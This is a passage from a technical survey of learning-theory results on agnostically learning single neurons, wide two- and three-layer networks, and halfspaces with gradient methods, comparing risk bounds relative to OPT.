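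The earlier example y = |x₁| shows that this method cannot always match the best ReLU. There E[yx] = 0, so the surrogate's minimiser is the zero neuron, with risk 1, while the best ReLU has risk 0.5. On the same data, gradient descent on the squared loss with small steps reaches one of the two best ReLUs from almost any nonzero start.

Diakonikolas, Goel and colleagues (2020), in *Approximation Schemes for ReLU Regression*, proved a constant factor for every isotropic log-concave distribution, answering the question that Goel and colleagues had posed. They describe the argument in terms of Chow parameters, the vector E[f(x)x] for a function f. The surrogate gradient is the difference between the Chow parameters of the neuron and those of the labels. At the minimum the two are equal, so the proof has to show that neurons with similar Chow parameters have similar weights. For a ReLU on isotropic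 log-concave inputs, there is a constant μ > 0 such that, for all weight vectors w and u,

(g(w) − g(u))·(w − u) ≥ μ‖w − u‖².

This property, strong convexity, holds because log-concave distributions put enough probability near the origin, spread over enough directions, that two different ReLUs must disagree on a substantial share of inputs. For Gaussians, μ = 1/2. The calculation above then works with distance OPT^(1/2)/μ in place of 2·OPT^(1/2).

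With labels bounded by 1, the algorithm needs about d/ε² examples, up to logarithmic factors. Diakonikolas and colleagues showed that it is enough to bound the empirical gradient from below along the line from the current weights to the minimiser. Requiring the gradient to be accurate in every direction would have taken about d⁴ examples.

This argument does not work for the sigmoid. Two sigmoids with large weights can give nearly the same outputs even when their weights are far apart, so no strong convexity constant holds for all pairs of weight vectors.

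### An improper learner with factor 1 + δ

The same 2020 paper brings the factor as close to 1 as desired with an improper learner. The theorem assumes sub-Gaussian inputs (tails at least as light as a Gaussian's), labels between 0 and 1, a vector v of length at most 1, and OPT below some constant. The algorithm also takes OPT as an input.

It starts by minimising the surrogate, which gives a w within order OPT^(1/2) of v. It then splits the inputs according to w·x, with a cut-off t equal to OPT^(1/2) times a factor of order √(log(1/δ)):

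1. Where w·x > t, the best ReLU is almost always active and equal to v·x. The algorithm fits a linear function by least squares, which does at least as well there as v·x.
2. Where w·x < −t, the best ReLU is almost always 0, and the algorithm outputs 0.
3. In the band between −t and t, the algorithm fits a polynomial of degree 1/δ³. The ReLU's values in this band are mostly of order OPT^(1/2), so a polynomial that approximates it to within a small fraction of that size adds only a small fraction of OPT to the risk.

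Together the pieces achieve (1 + δ)·OPT + ε. Only the starting stage is gradient descent on a neuron.

The number of examples and the running time are of order (d/(δ³ν²))^(1/δ³)/ε², where ν measures the width of the input distribution. This is polynomial in d for any fixed δ, but the exponent is 8 for δ = 0.5 and 1,000 for δ = 0.1. With d = 100, ν = 1 and δ = 0.5, the formula gives about 10²³ before dividing by ε². The scheme shows that any constant factor above 1 can be achieved in polynomial time, but it is not a practical alternative to training a ReLU.

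### Sharpness

Strong convexity compares every pair of weight vectors, while the proof of a constant factor only ever compares w with v. Wang, Zarifis and colleagues (2023), in *Robustly Learning a Single Neuron via Sharpness*, built a proof on the weaker property. Write ḡ(w) = E[(σ(w·x) − σ(v·x))x] for the surrogate gradient that would result if v fitted every label. The noise-free surrogate is μ-sharp if

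ḡ(w)·(w − v) ≥ μ‖w − v‖²

for every w of length at most 2‖v‖. Optimisation theorists call inequalities of this type local error bounds, because a small gradient guarantees that w is close to v.

When the input is always the number 1 and v = 1, the ReLU outputs 0 for negative w, so ḡ(w) = −1. The surrogate is therefore a straight line there and is not strongly convex. It is still sharp for negative w above −2, because gradient steps from there move w towards v, and ḡ(w)(w − 1) = 1 − w is at least (1 − w)²/3.

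The proof requires the inputs to satisfy a margin condition and a tail condition. Under the margin condition, the inputs with v·x ≥ γ‖v‖, on which the best neuron is clearly active, must alone contribute at least λ to the average of (u·x)² in every direction u. The tail condition requires the probability that |u·x| > r to fall at least as fast as 1/r^(4+ρ), for some ρ > 0. Earlier proofs needed the inputs to be spread out in every direction or plane, with exponentially light tails. Wang and colleagues cover those distributions as well as heavy-tailed ones and some discrete ones, such as discrete Gaussians.

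These conditions suffice because ḡ(w)·(w − v) is the average of |σ(w·x) − σ(v·x)|·|w·x − v·x|, since σ is non-decreasing. No term is negative, so counting only the inputs with a margin gives a lower bound. Let β be the smallest slope of σ on the positive side. If w·x is also positive, the term is at least β(w·x − v·x)². If w·x is negative, the outputs still differ by at least β(v·x), and the margin keeps v·x away from 0. The term is then again at least a constant times (w·x − v·x)², unless w·x is very negative, which the tail condition makes rare. The margin condition turns the average into a multiple of ‖w − v‖². This gives μ of order λ²γβρ/B, where B is the constant in the tail condition.

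Real labels change the surrogate gradient to g(w) = ḡ(w) + q, where q = E[(σ(v·x) − y)x]. The vector q does not depend on w. If the average of (u·x)² is at most 1 in every direction, its length is at most OPT^(1/2). Therefore

g(w)·(w − v) ≥ μ‖w − v‖² − OPT^(1/2)·‖w − v‖.

When w is farther than 2·OPT^(1/2)/μ from v, the right-hand side is at least (μ/2)‖w − v‖², so a small enough descent step moves w closer to v. Within that radius, the labels can prevent this, but w already has risk O(OPT).

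### Linear convergence from the sharpness inequality

The distance argument of the bounded-data proof now gives a much faster rate. Assume exact gradients, a ReLU and the same normalisation of the inputs, and write D = ‖w − v‖². One step of size η changes D to

D − 2η g(w)·(w − v) + η²‖g(w)‖².

Young's inequality gives g(w)·(w − v) ≥ μD/2 − OPT/(2μ). The gradient has length at most D^(1/2) + OPT^(1/2), so its square is at most 2D + 2·OPT. With η = μ/4, and since μ cannot exceed 1, the new squared distance is at most

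(1 − μ²/8)·D + (3/8)·OPT.

Each step removes a fixed fraction of the distance and adds back a fixed multiple of OPT. If descent starts at w = 0, then after T steps

D ≤ (1 − μ²/8)^T·‖v‖² + 3·OPT/μ².

(If 3·OPT/μ² is larger than ‖v‖², the starting weights already satisfy the bound.) Since R(w) ≤ 2·OPT + 2D, the risk is at most (2 + 6/μ²)·OPT plus a term that shrinks exponentially in T.

For Gaussian inputs, μ = 1/2, so the factor is 26. If v has length 1, about 310 steps bring the extra term below 0.0001, and about 145 more reduce it by another factor of 100. In the bounded-data proof, the number of steps grows in proportion to 1/OPT. The guarantee here also applies to the last weight vector, so the learner does not need held-out data to choose among the iterates.

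The algorithm of Wang and colleagues uses a fresh batch of examples at each step and clips very large labels. It provably reaches loss O(OPT) + ε with probability at least 2/3. For inputs with exponentially light tails, it needs about d examples times a power of log(1/ε). The dependence on ε is mild because the variance of a batch gradient is proportional to OPT + ‖w − v‖², which falls as the weights improve. Estimating w̄ = 2E[yx] directly from n Gaussian examples leaves a squared distance from w̄ of order d/n even if OPT = 0, so it takes about d/ε examples to bring it down to ε.

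Inputs with heavier tails require more samples. If the probability that |u·x| > r falls like 1/r^k with k > 4, the sample size is about d·(1/ε)^(2/(k−4)), or d/ε for k = 6. The running time is proportional to the size of the data.

The theorem also covers leaky ReLUs and other non-decreasing activations with a bounded slope that stays above some β > 0 for positive inputs. Wang and colleagues adapt it to GELU and Swish, two smooth activations that dip slightly before rising. *Learning a Single Neuron Robustly to Distributional Shifts and Adversarial Label Noise* (2024) proves a constant-factor guarantee for a learner whose training inputs follow a different distribution from the one used to measure its error.

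### Descent on the squared loss itself

Practitioners minimise the squared loss, not the surrogate, so it matters whether gradient descent on the squared loss also achieves O(OPT). Label errors do not prevent this. The square root in the ReLU proof of Frei and colleagues came from replacing ‖w − v‖ by its upper bound of 1 in the cross term. If one keeps that factor, the effect of the label errors shrinks as w approaches v, as it does for the surrogate. On isotropic inputs the bound B is also unnecessary, because only the component of x along w − v matters. Where the progress term is at least μ‖w − v‖², gradient descent keeps moving w closer to v until ‖w − v‖² is of order OPT, which removes the square root.

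The difficulty is that the progress term can be much smaller than μ‖w − v‖². For Gaussian inputs and noise-free labels, the two gradients are

- surrogate: w/2 − v/2
- squared loss, halved: w/2 − ((π − θ)v + ‖v‖ sin θ · w/‖w‖)/(2π),

where θ is the angle between w and v. The coefficient of v in the squared-loss gradient is (π − θ)/(2π), which is the probability that both neurons are active on the same input. If w points in the same direction as v, this is 1/2 and the gradients agree. If w points in the opposite direction, it is 0, and descent shrinks w towards the origin without ever turning it towards v. A random start is almost never exactly opposite to v, but in a cone around that direction the pull is so weak that label errors of size OPT^(1/2) can cancel it.

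Diakonikolas, Kontonis, Tzamos and Zarifis (2022) showed that essentially all stationary points of the squared loss, with a regularisation term where needed, are approximately optimal. Their result covers isotropic log-concave inputs and a broader class of light-tailed continuous distributions whose low-dimensional projections have density bounded below. Learning a ReLU takes about d times a power of log(1/ε) examples.

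The same paper gave the first polynomial-time constant-factor learner for the sigmoid, even for Gaussian inputs. The learner uses about d/ε examples, and no algorithm can use substantially fewer. In the bounded-data theorem for sigmoids, by contrast, the factor grows with the length of the inputs.

Awasthi and colleagues added a bias to the ReLU and analysed plain gradient descent on half the squared loss. They compare with ReLUs σ(w·x + b) where 1/C₁ ≤ ‖w‖ ≤ C₁ and |b| ≤ C₂, for constants C₁ and C₂. The bound on |b| excludes large positive biases, which make the neuron nearly linear, and large negative ones, which make it nearly zero. The inputs are standard Gaussian, and each step uses the exact population gradient, starting from b = 0 and a random w with a symmetric distribution. With at least constant probability, one of the first poly(d, 1/ε) iterates has risk O(OPT) + ε.

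A learner can raise the success probability by restarting several times. Awasthi and colleagues also extended the theorem to finite samples and to other input distributions with bounded fourth moments and enough spread. The extension does not require a density in every plane, so some discrete distributions may qualify. For strongly negative biases, *Agnostic Learning of Arbitrary ReLU Activation under Gaussian Marginals* (2024) uses a different kind of algorithm.

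### When the activation is unknown

All the results so far assume a known σ. If σ is an unknown non-decreasing function with slope at most 1, the surrogate to minimise is also unknown.

*Agnostically Learning Single-Index Models using Omnipredictors* (Gollakota, Gopalan, Klivans and Stavropoulos, 2023) achieves a risk of O(W·OPT^(1/2)) + ε, where W bounds the length of v, and requires only that the inputs have bounded second moments. The learner outputs an omnipredictor, which is a single predictor that competes with the best function in a class for many losses at once. Here the losses are the surrogates of all the possible activations. The learner is improper because it outputs a general predictor instead of a neuron.

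A short argument for known σ shows where the square root comes from. Suppose w minimises the surrogate among weight vectors of length at most W. Then g(w)·(w − v) ≤ 0, because otherwise moving towards v would lower the loss. Rearranging, and using the fact that σ has slope at most 1,

E[(σ(w·x) − σ(v·x))²] ≤ E[(y − σ(v·x))(w·x − v·x)] ≤ 2W·OPT^(1/2),

if the average of (u·x)² is at most 1 in every direction. This uses convexity but not sharpness. Without sharpness, a small gap between the outputs does not force w to be close to v, so ‖w − v‖ on the right can be as large as 2W.

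Zarifis and colleagues proved a constant-factor guarantee in *Robustly Learning Single-Index Models via Alignment Sharpness* (2024), but only for a narrower class of activations and under stronger conditions on the inputs. The activation's slope must stay above a positive constant for positive arguments, which excludes the sigmoid, and the inputs must be well spread, as they are under log-concave distributions. Their algorithm alternates between fitting the best activation for the current weights and taking a surrogate gradient step with that activation.

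The sharpness inequality must change because the function no longer determines the length of v. Doubling the weights and replacing σ(z) by σ(z/2) gives the same function. Alignment sharpness therefore measures progress by the part of v perpendicular to w, which is zero when the two vectors point in the same or opposite directions.

The table omits logarithmic factors in d. In the rows for an unknown activation, the algorithm competes with the best combination of weights and activation.

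| Result | Activation | Inputs | What the algorithm minimises | Risk, up to ε | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goel and colleagues, 2019 | ReLU | Gaussian | classification error on thresholded labels | O(OPT^(2/3)) | polynomial |
| Frei and colleagues, 2020 | ReLU | bounded, spread out in every plane | squared loss | O(OPT^(1/2)), with a factor that grows with d | about 1/ε⁴ |
| Diakonikolas and colleagues, 2020 | ReLU | isotropic log-concave | surrogate | O(OPT) | d/ε² |
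| Diakonikolas and colleagues, 2020, improper | ReLU | sub-Gaussian | surrogate, then squared loss by region | (1 + δ)·OPT | about d^(1/δ³)/ε² for fixed δ |
| Diakonikolas and colleagues, 2022 | ReLU | isotropic log-concave and similar | squared loss | O(OPT) | d·polylog(1/ε) |
| Diakonikolas and colleagues, 2022 | sigmoid | isotropic log-concave and similar | squared loss, regularised | O(OPT) | d/ε |
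| Awasthi and colleagues, 2022 | ReLU with bounded bias | Gaussian and similar | squared loss | O(OPT), with constant probability, at one iterate | polynomial |
| Wang and colleagues, 2023 | non-decreasing, slope bounded above, and below on the positive side | margin along v, tails lighter than 1/r⁴ | surrogate | O(OPT) | d·polylog(1/ε) for light tails |
| *Agnostically Learning Single-Index Models using Omnipredictors*, 2023 | unknown, non-decreasing, bounded slope | bounded second moments | surrogates of all activations at once | O(W·OPT^(1/2)) | polynomial |
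| *Robustly Learning Single-Index Models via Alignment Sharpness*, 2024 | unknown, slope bounded above, and below on the positive side | log-concave and similar | surrogate with a refitted activation | O(OPT) | polynomial |

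## Proofs for wide networks compared with smoother networks or polynomials

The constant factor on OPT disappears if an improper learner trains a large network and OPT is the lowest loss in a class of smaller, smoother networks. Allen-Zhu, Li and Liang (2018) proved in *Learning and Generalization in Overparameterized Neural Networks, Going Beyond Two Layers* that SGD then reaches OPT + ε for arbitrary labels and almost arbitrary inputs. The proof requires a very wide network, and approximating ReLU neurons within the comparison class requires exponentially high complexity.

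### The two-layer theorem

The learner f is a two-layer ReLU network of width m, with hidden weights wᵢ, biases bᵢ and output weights aᵢ. SGD changes only the hidden weights, while the biases and output weights keep their initial values. The initial hidden weights and biases are Gaussian with variance 1/m. The initial output weights are Gaussian with a small standard deviation s, of order ε up to logarithmic factors.

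The comparison class consists of sums of p smooth neurons,

g(x) = c₁φ(v₁·x) + … + cₚφ(vₚ·x),

where each vⱼ has length 1, each cⱼ lies between −1 and 1, and φ has a convergent power series. (The full class also allows several outputs and an extra linear factor on each neuron.)

The only assumption about the inputs is that each x has length 1 and last coordinate 1/2. Rescaling any bounded inputs and adding two coordinates makes them satisfy this, and the constant coordinate gives the comparison neurons a bias. The loss must be convex in the network's output, with slope at most 1. Allen-Zhu and colleagues give cross-entropy and, for bounded labels, the squared loss as examples.

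If m is at least some polynomial in 1/ε and in the complexity of φ, then with high probability over the random start, SGD satisfies

average population risk over the first T iterates ≤ OPT + ε, with T of order p²·C_s(φ)²/ε².

The left side is also an average over the random examples that SGD draws, so a learner that stops at a random step has expected risk at most OPT + ε. C_s(φ) is computed from the power series of φ, and T depends on the width only through logarithms.

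With p = 1 and a sigmoid φ, the wide network competes with the best single sigmoid whose weight vector has length 1. When gradient descent trains a single sigmoid directly, on inputs of length at most 1, the theorem of Frei and colleagues gives only a bound of about 164·OPT + ε.

### How the power series of φ sets the cost

Write φ(z) = c₀ + c₁z + c₂z² + …, and let K be a large constant, for which Allen-Zhu and colleagues suggest 10⁴. They define two measures:

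C_s(φ) = K · Σ (i + 1)^1.75 · |cᵢ|

C_ε(φ) = Σ [Kⁱ + (K·√(log(1/ε)/i))ⁱ] · |cᵢ|.

C_s controls the number of examples and C_ε the width. With K = 10⁴ the values are:

| Activation φ | C_s(φ) | C_ε(φ) |
|---|---|---|
| z² | 6.8 × 10⁴ | about 10⁸ times a factor of order log(1/ε) |
| eᶻ − 1 | 9.6 × 10⁴ | more than 10^4342 |
| sigmoid | 1.6 × 10⁴ | a power of 1/ε |
| ReLU, approximated to within ε | at most 2^(O(1/ε)) | 2^(O(1/ε)) |

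The coefficients of the sigmoid shrink roughly like π^(−i), so the sum in C_s converges but the sum of Kⁱ|cᵢ| does not. Truncating the series at degree O(log(1/ε)) changes the sigmoid by at most ε. The largest remaining term is K raised to a multiple of log(1/ε), which is a power of 1/ε.

A ReLU has no power series around 0 because of its kink, so the theorem can only cover it through a smooth approximation. Sergei Bernstein showed in the 1910s that the best polynomial of degree N approximates |z| on the interval from −1 to 1 with an error of about 0.28/N. The ReLU is (z + |z|)/2, so its error is half as large, and an error of 0.01 requires degree 14. K¹⁴ is already 10⁵⁶. The degree grows like 1/ε, so the bound grows exponentially in 1/ε. Allen-Zhu and colleagues left open whether a sub-exponential bound on the number of examples is possible for ReLU targets.

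The measure also grows with the length of the comparison weights. A weight vector of length B has the same effect as one of length 1 with φ(z) replaced by φ(Bz), which multiplies cᵢ by Bⁱ. If the d input coordinates are ±1, rescaling the inputs to length 1 turns comparison weights of length 1 into weights of length √d. For φ(z) = z^q, C_s then grows like d^(q/2) and the number of steps like d^q. So the bound can still depend on the dimension, even though the theorem allows any input distribution. For sigmoids, the dependence on B cannot be polynomial under standard hardness assumptions, which is why a guarantee of OPT + ε does not contradict the hardness results for single neurons.

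The theorem's constants are far outside the practical range. It applies only when ε is below 1/(p·C_s). For a single neuron with φ(z) = z², ε must be below about 1.5 × 10⁻⁵, and the formula for T gives at least 2 × 10¹⁹ steps.

Extra width still helps because it allows comparison classes with a larger p and a less smooth φ, and enlarging the class can lower OPT but never raise it. Neither the network nor SGD uses φ, so the guarantee for a single training run holds against every comparison class whose complexity is small enough for the chosen width, step size and number of steps.

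### Why the proof reaches OPT + ε

A ReLU neuron is on for an input x if wᵢ·x + bᵢ is positive, and off otherwise. Let G be the network in which every neuron keeps the on/off state it had for x at the start of training, while its weights still change. G is linear in the hidden weights, so a convex loss applied to G is convex in those weights. For a ReLU network, G equals the linearisation in the hidden weights around the random start. The neural tangent kernel (NTK) is the kernel of this linear model.

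G stays close to the real network f because training barely moves each neuron. The gradient for one neuron is at most of order s, and the step size is of order 1/(εm), so a neuron moves by at most about p²C_s²/(ε²m) over T steps. At the start, wᵢ·x + bᵢ is typically about 1/√m in size, so it is close enough to 0 for the neuron to switch in only a fraction of about p²C_s²/(ε²√m) of the neurons. The gap between f and G is therefore at most of order p⁴C_s⁴/(ε³√m). Keeping this gap below ε requires a width of about (p·C_s/ε)⁸, or 10⁷⁷ neurons in the example with φ(z) = z².

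The proof also needs a good set of weights close to the start. The case φ(z) = z shows how the random neurons provide one. Let u be a standard Gaussian vector and β an independent standard Gaussian number. For every x of length 1,

E[2√π · (u·v) · 1{u·x + β ≥ 0}] = v·x,

where 1{…} is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Each neuron's on/off state is random, but a suitably weighted average of these states recovers v·x exactly. Up to scale, the m hidden neurons are m independent draws of (u, β). A small change to each neuron's weights, proportional to aᵢ·2√π(uᵢ·v)/(s²m), makes the sum of their outputs equal to such an average.

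For a power zⁱ, a Hermite polynomial of degree i in u·v replaces the linear weighting 2√π(u·v). For a general φ, the weighting is a sum of these polynomials with coefficients proportional to the cᵢ. The weighting's absolute value is at most C_ε(φ), which determines how many neurons the average needs, and its root mean square is at most C_s(φ).

Each of the m neurons contributes only a 1/m share of the target, so the total change Δ*, measured as the Euclidean length over all hidden weights, is at most about p·C_s/(s√m) and shrinks as the network gets wider. The output of the untrained network is of order s, which is small enough to include in the error ε.

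The last part is the standard regret bound for online gradient descent. Let Δₜ be the change in the hidden weights after t steps and ∇ the gradient of the loss at that point. Convexity gives

loss(Δₜ) − loss(Δ*) ≤ ∇·(Δₜ − Δ*).

The one-neuron proofs already related this inner product to the change in squared distance over one step of size η. When one adds that relation over T steps, the squared distances cancel except for the first and the last. The gradient has length at most about s√m, so

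average excess loss ≤ ‖Δ*‖²/(2ηT) + ηs²m/2.

The best choice of η makes the right side ‖Δ*‖·s√m/√T, which equals p·C_s/√T. Both s and m cancel, so the number of steps hardly depends on the width. Setting the excess equal to ε gives T = p²C_s²/ε².

Convexity compares the loss at Δₜ directly with the loss at Δ*, whatever the labels are. The one-neuron proofs have to bound the labels separately in their cross term, but this proof does not, so no factor appears in front of OPT.

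If SGD draws a fresh example at every step, the same argument applies to the population risk, and T examples are enough. If it draws repeatedly from a fixed training set, the proof also has to bound the gap between training and population risk. The published proof of that bound needs about 1/ε⁴ examples. Allen-Zhu and colleagues mention, but do not present, a longer argument that lowers this to 1/ε².

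The argument works because f behaves like a linear model with fixed random features, so kernel regression with the NTK would have essentially the same guarantee. The argument therefore gives no reason to prefer a neural network to a kernel method.

### What a third layer adds

Allen-Zhu and colleagues also proved a theorem for ReLU networks with two hidden layers, in which both hidden weight matrices change during training. The comparison class contains networks of the form Φ(sum of smooth neurons) and products of such functions with other sums of smooth neurons, including cos(100·v₁·x)·exp(100·v₂·x). Networks with two hidden layers can learn this function with resources polynomial in 1/ε, but they did not know how to do this with one hidden layer.

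For any γ between 0 and 1/4, the risk is at most (1 + γ)·OPT + ε with probability at least 0.99. The number of examples is of order 1/ε² times the square of the class's complexity and depends on the width only logarithmically. The number of steps is polynomial in the width. The complexities of the two layers compound because the inner layer's C_ε sets the scale at which the outer function's power series is evaluated.

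Plain SGD does not suffice for this proof, because the two weight matrices multiply each other and the loss is no longer nearly convex. So many neurons in the second hidden layer switch during training that the frozen network G no longer approximates f. The algorithm adds several steps to SGD:

- Gaussian noise on the weights smooths out the kinks of the ReLU, so that second derivatives are meaningful.
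- Random signs, one per neuron in the first hidden layer, multiply the changes to both matrices, in a way that resembles dropout.
- A penalty spreads the weights evenly across neurons.
- Weight decay shrinks the whole network slightly after each round.
- At the end, the algorithm draws many noisy copies of the network and keeps the one with the lowest training loss.

The proof shows that the algorithm cannot get stuck at a bad network. Suppose the current network F has a risk well above OPT. Weight decay replaces F by (1 − η)F. There are small matrices W* and V* whose product reproduces a good comparison function F*. If the algorithm adds √η·W* and √η·V* with matching random signs, every term that contains only one of them averages to zero. In the term that contains both, the signs multiply to +1, which leaves ηF*. The new output is (1 − η)F + ηF*, which has lower risk than F because the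 loss is convex. Some direction therefore reduces the objective to second order, and noisy SGD provably escapes points where such a direction exists.

Without the random signs, the bound on the number of examples grows like m^(3/2). Allen-Zhu and colleagues expect the added noise to be unnecessary in practice.

### Polynomials as the comparison class

Vempala and Wilmes (2019), in *Gradient Descent for One-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks*, compared a trained network with the best polynomial of degree at most k. They assumed that inputs are uniform on the unit sphere in d dimensions, which is much stronger than the assumptions in the previous theorems. The network is a sum of m units b_u·φ(u·x) without biases. The vectors u are fixed random points on the sphere. Gradient descent trains only the output weights b_u, starting from 0 and using the same m examples at every step.

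The labels are an arbitrary bounded function g(x). With m = d^(O(k))·poly(1/ε) units and d^(O(k))·log(1/ε) steps, the network's error comes within ε of the error of the best polynomial of degree k. The theorem requires g to be odd, meaning g(−x) = −g(x), for sigmoid units and even for ReLU units. Without a bias, a sigmoid contains only odd-degree components and a constant, and a ReLU contains only even-degree components and a linear one, so the network cannot fit components of other degrees.

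The published statement gives the wrong power of the error. It defines ε₀ as the root-mean-square distance between g and the best polynomial, then bounds the mean squared loss by ε₀ + ε. The proof adds squared norms. The part of the error above degree k contributes at most ε₀² and the rest contributes less than ε, so the bound should be ε₀² + ε. This is OPT + ε if OPT is the mean squared error of the best polynomial. If ε₀ is 0.1, the printed bound is 0.1 + ε and the proved one is 0.01 + ε. If ε₀ is above 1, the printed bound is smaller than the proved one.

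The analysis follows the remaining error H = g − f as a function on the sphere. One step of gradient descent changes H to approximately H − J(J(H)), where J averages H against the activation:

J(H)(u) = E[φ(u·x)·H(x)].

Any function on the sphere decomposes into harmonic polynomials, and by the Funk–Hecke theorem, J multiplies every harmonic polynomial of degree j by a constant αⱼ. Each step therefore multiplies the degree-j part of the error by about 1 − αⱼ². Since αⱼ shrinks by a power of d with each additional degree, gradient descent learns low degrees first. Vempala and Wilmes proved that, relative to the size of the remaining error, progress at degree j is faster than at a higher degree l by a factor of at least d^(Ω(l−j)), as long as neither part of the error is too small.

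The exponent in d^(O(k)) makes the network large even for modest degrees. In 100 dimensions, the harmonic polynomials of degree 4 form a space with about 4.4 million dimensions. A network with m fixed units can only produce functions in an m-dimensional space, so it needs millions of units to fit all of them.

Vempala and Wilmes derived a corollary for labels from a network of sigmoids without biases. If the hidden weight vectors have length at most B and the absolute values of the output weights add up to A, a polynomial of degree about B·log(AB/ε) approximates the network well enough. The resources needed are then d^(O(B·log(AB/ε))), so even for constant A and B the exponent of d grows as ε shrinks. The two-layer theorem of Allen-Zhu and colleagues avoids this growth, since for constant B the resources needed are a fixed power of 1/ε.

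Their lower bound shows that d^(Ω(k)) is unavoidable for a large group of algorithms. The hard functions are Pₖ(u·x), one for each of D random directions u, where Pₖ is the Gegenbauer polynomial of degree k, a standard harmonic polynomial that depends on one direction. Two random directions in high dimension are almost perpendicular, so two of these functions have a correlation of only d^(−Ω(k)). A statistical query that tests for one of them therefore gives almost no information about the others.

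As a result, for any D up to nearly exp(√d), an algorithm that uses correlational queries needs on the order of D queries to reach an error below a fixed constant, unless each answer is more accurate than an average over d^(Ω(k)) examples. The bound holds even with noise-free labels, where about k·log d examples contain enough information to identify the right polynomial. It covers gradient descent on the squared loss for any network architecture, as long as the gradients are averages with this limited accuracy.

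Vempala and Wilmes extended the lower bound to queries that depend on the label in other ways, but only if they change slowly with the label once it is divided by its largest possible value. This restriction is severe for the hard functions. With d = 100 and k = 4, the largest value is about 2,100 times the typical one, so a slowly varying query barely changes between a typical label and zero. The extended bound therefore does not rule out faster learning by SGD that reuses examples.

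### A residual network that beats every kernel method

The proofs for two-layer networks and for trained output weights rely on features that stay close to their random starting values. Even the three-layer theorem does not show an advantage of networks over kernels, because other kernels can learn roughly the same class. *What Can ResNet Learn Efficiently, Going Beyond Kernels?* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2019) proves such an advantage for a three-layer network with a skip connection, which adds the output of the first hidden layer to the final output.

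The comparison class contains functions of the form

H(x) = F(x) + α·G(F(x)),

where F and G are two-layer networks with smooth activations and α is small. F is a simple base signal, and α·G(F(x)) is a more complicated correction built from it. The theorem makes no assumption about the input distribution beyond a normalisation. Plain SGD trains both hidden layers at once, using one fresh example per step.

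In the agnostic version, OPT is the risk of the best H in the class under half the squared error. If the width is a large enough polynomial, SGD reaches a risk of

O(OPT) + (a floor of order α⁴).

The floor also contains the fourth power of G's complexity and logarithmic factors. The constant in O(OPT) is unspecified. Reaching a final error δ, where δ is at least OPT plus the floor, takes on the order of C_s(F)²/δ² steps. Because the floor does not shrink with more data or more steps, this result is weaker than the usual constant-factor guarantee.

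The floor arises because the first hidden layer has to learn F from labels that also contain α·G(F(x)), so it can recover F only up to an error of order α. The second layer applies G to this imperfect copy, which gives an error of order α² in α·G, or α⁴ after squaring. A network that learned F and ignored α·G(F(x)) would have a squared error of order α². Allen-Zhu and Li report that a follow-up analysis removes the floor by showing that joint training gradually corrects the first layer, an effect they call backward feature correction.

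The separation from kernels uses a family of targets with no label noise. The inputs are drawn uniformly from the points whose coordinates are all ±1/√d. F picks out k hidden coordinates and rescales them to ±1, and G multiplies them together, so there are d-choose-k possible targets.

A kernel method with N examples outputs a weighted sum of N functions, one for each example, so its output always lies in an N-dimensional space. The d-choose-k possible products are mutually orthogonal functions. If N is at most a thousandth of the number of products, the space captures on average at most a thousandth of each product, and it misses most of the product for at least 99% of the targets. Allen-Zhu and Li conclude that any such kernel method has a squared error above α²/16 on those targets. With d = 1,000 and k = 4, this holds for up to 41 million examples. The same argument applies to linear regression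 on any fixed set of D features, with D in place of N.

The residual network needs far fewer examples because it first finds the k coordinates and then only has to learn a function of k variables. With α = d^(−0.1), about d^1.8 examples bring its error down to α^3.9, while a kernel method needs on the order of d^k examples to get below α²/16. This comparison is asymptotic. Even if the hidden constant in the network's error were 1, α⁴ would be smaller than α²/16 only for α below 1/4, which requires more than a million dimensions for this choice of α.

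### Deeper networks, noisy data and random interpolation

*Sharper Guarantees for Learning Neural Network Classifiers with Gradient Methods* (Taheri, Thrampoulidis and Mazumdar, 2025) extends the near-convexity argument to networks with any number L of hidden layers, for smooth activations such as tanh, labels of ±1 and the logistic loss log(1 + e^(−y·f(x))). The proof relies on a curvature bound instead of frozen on/off states. At distance R from the random start, the second derivatives of the network's output are at most of order R^(3L)/√m, so a wide network is almost linear in its weights over a large region.

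The guarantee compares gradient descent with any weight vector w* for the same network at distance ρ from the initial weights. If the width is at least a constant times (6ρ)^(6L+4), the training loss after T steps of size η is at most 4ρ²/(ηT). For L = 2 hidden layers and ρ = 1, (6ρ)^(6L+4) is about 2.8 × 10¹².

This theorem suits clean data better than noisy data. It requires ρ² to be at least ηT times the training loss of w*, so the bound never falls below four times that loss. If no nearby network fits the labels, ρ must also grow with T, which increases the required width. Taheri and colleagues therefore proved a separate theorem for noisy data. With a width polynomial in the number of examples n, gradient descent comes within order 1/√n of the optimal logistic loss after about √n steps. This guarantee is additive, but it bounds the logistic loss, not the classification error.

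Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, asked how much of this depends on gradient descent. Their learner is a ReLU network of width m and depth L, with bounded weights drawn uniformly at random from all settings that fit all n training labels to within a tolerance τ. If a smaller ReLU network, of width r and depth q, matches the true function to within τ/2, then with high probability the random network is off by more than τ on at most a fraction of order r·q·m·L/n of fresh inputs, up to logarithmic factors.

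The proof compares volumes in the space of weights. The large network can imitate the small one when strongly negative biases switch off its extra neurons. The weights leading out of those neurons can then take any value, so only about r·m of the m² weights in each layer have to stay in a narrow range. The settings that imitate the small network make up at least a fraction e^(−r·m·L·c) of the whole space, where c is of order q up to logarithms. A setting that is wrong on a fraction t of inputs fits n random examples with probability at most e^(−tn). Once tn is well above r·m·L·c, the imitating settings take up more volume than all the bad settings that still fit the examples.

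The result applies directly to small networks of ReLU neurons, so it avoids the exponential factor that comes from approximating those neurons by smooth functions. A wide network can compete with a small ReLU network using a moderate number of examples, so the 2^(O(1/ε)) in the theorem of Allen-Zhu and colleagues is not a lower limit on how many examples are needed. However, Madhow and Wang describe their learning rule as unrealistic because drawing the random sample of weights it requires is computationally infeasible.

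Their learner also handles wrong labels less well. If an adversary changes a fraction ν of the labels by a bounded amount, the random network still has to fit every label, and the bound on the fraction of inputs it gets wrong is about m·q·ν, plus a term that shrinks with n. With a width of 100 and 1% of the labels changed, this bound is at least 1, so it gives no guarantee. The SGD guarantee in the two-layer theorem instead improves with width, because it never requires the network to fit wrong labels, and a wider network only enlarges the class it competes with.

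## Proofs for classifiers trained on wrong labels

In classification the label y is +1 or −1, and the goal is to predict it correctly on as many new inputs as possible. A halfspace predicts the sign of w·x, and its error rate is the probability that this sign differs from y. OPT now means the lowest error rate of any halfspace through the origin, and v is the weight vector of that halfspace, scaled to length 1. If OPT is 1%, the labels are what an adversary could produce by starting with labels that v fits perfectly and flipping 1% of them.

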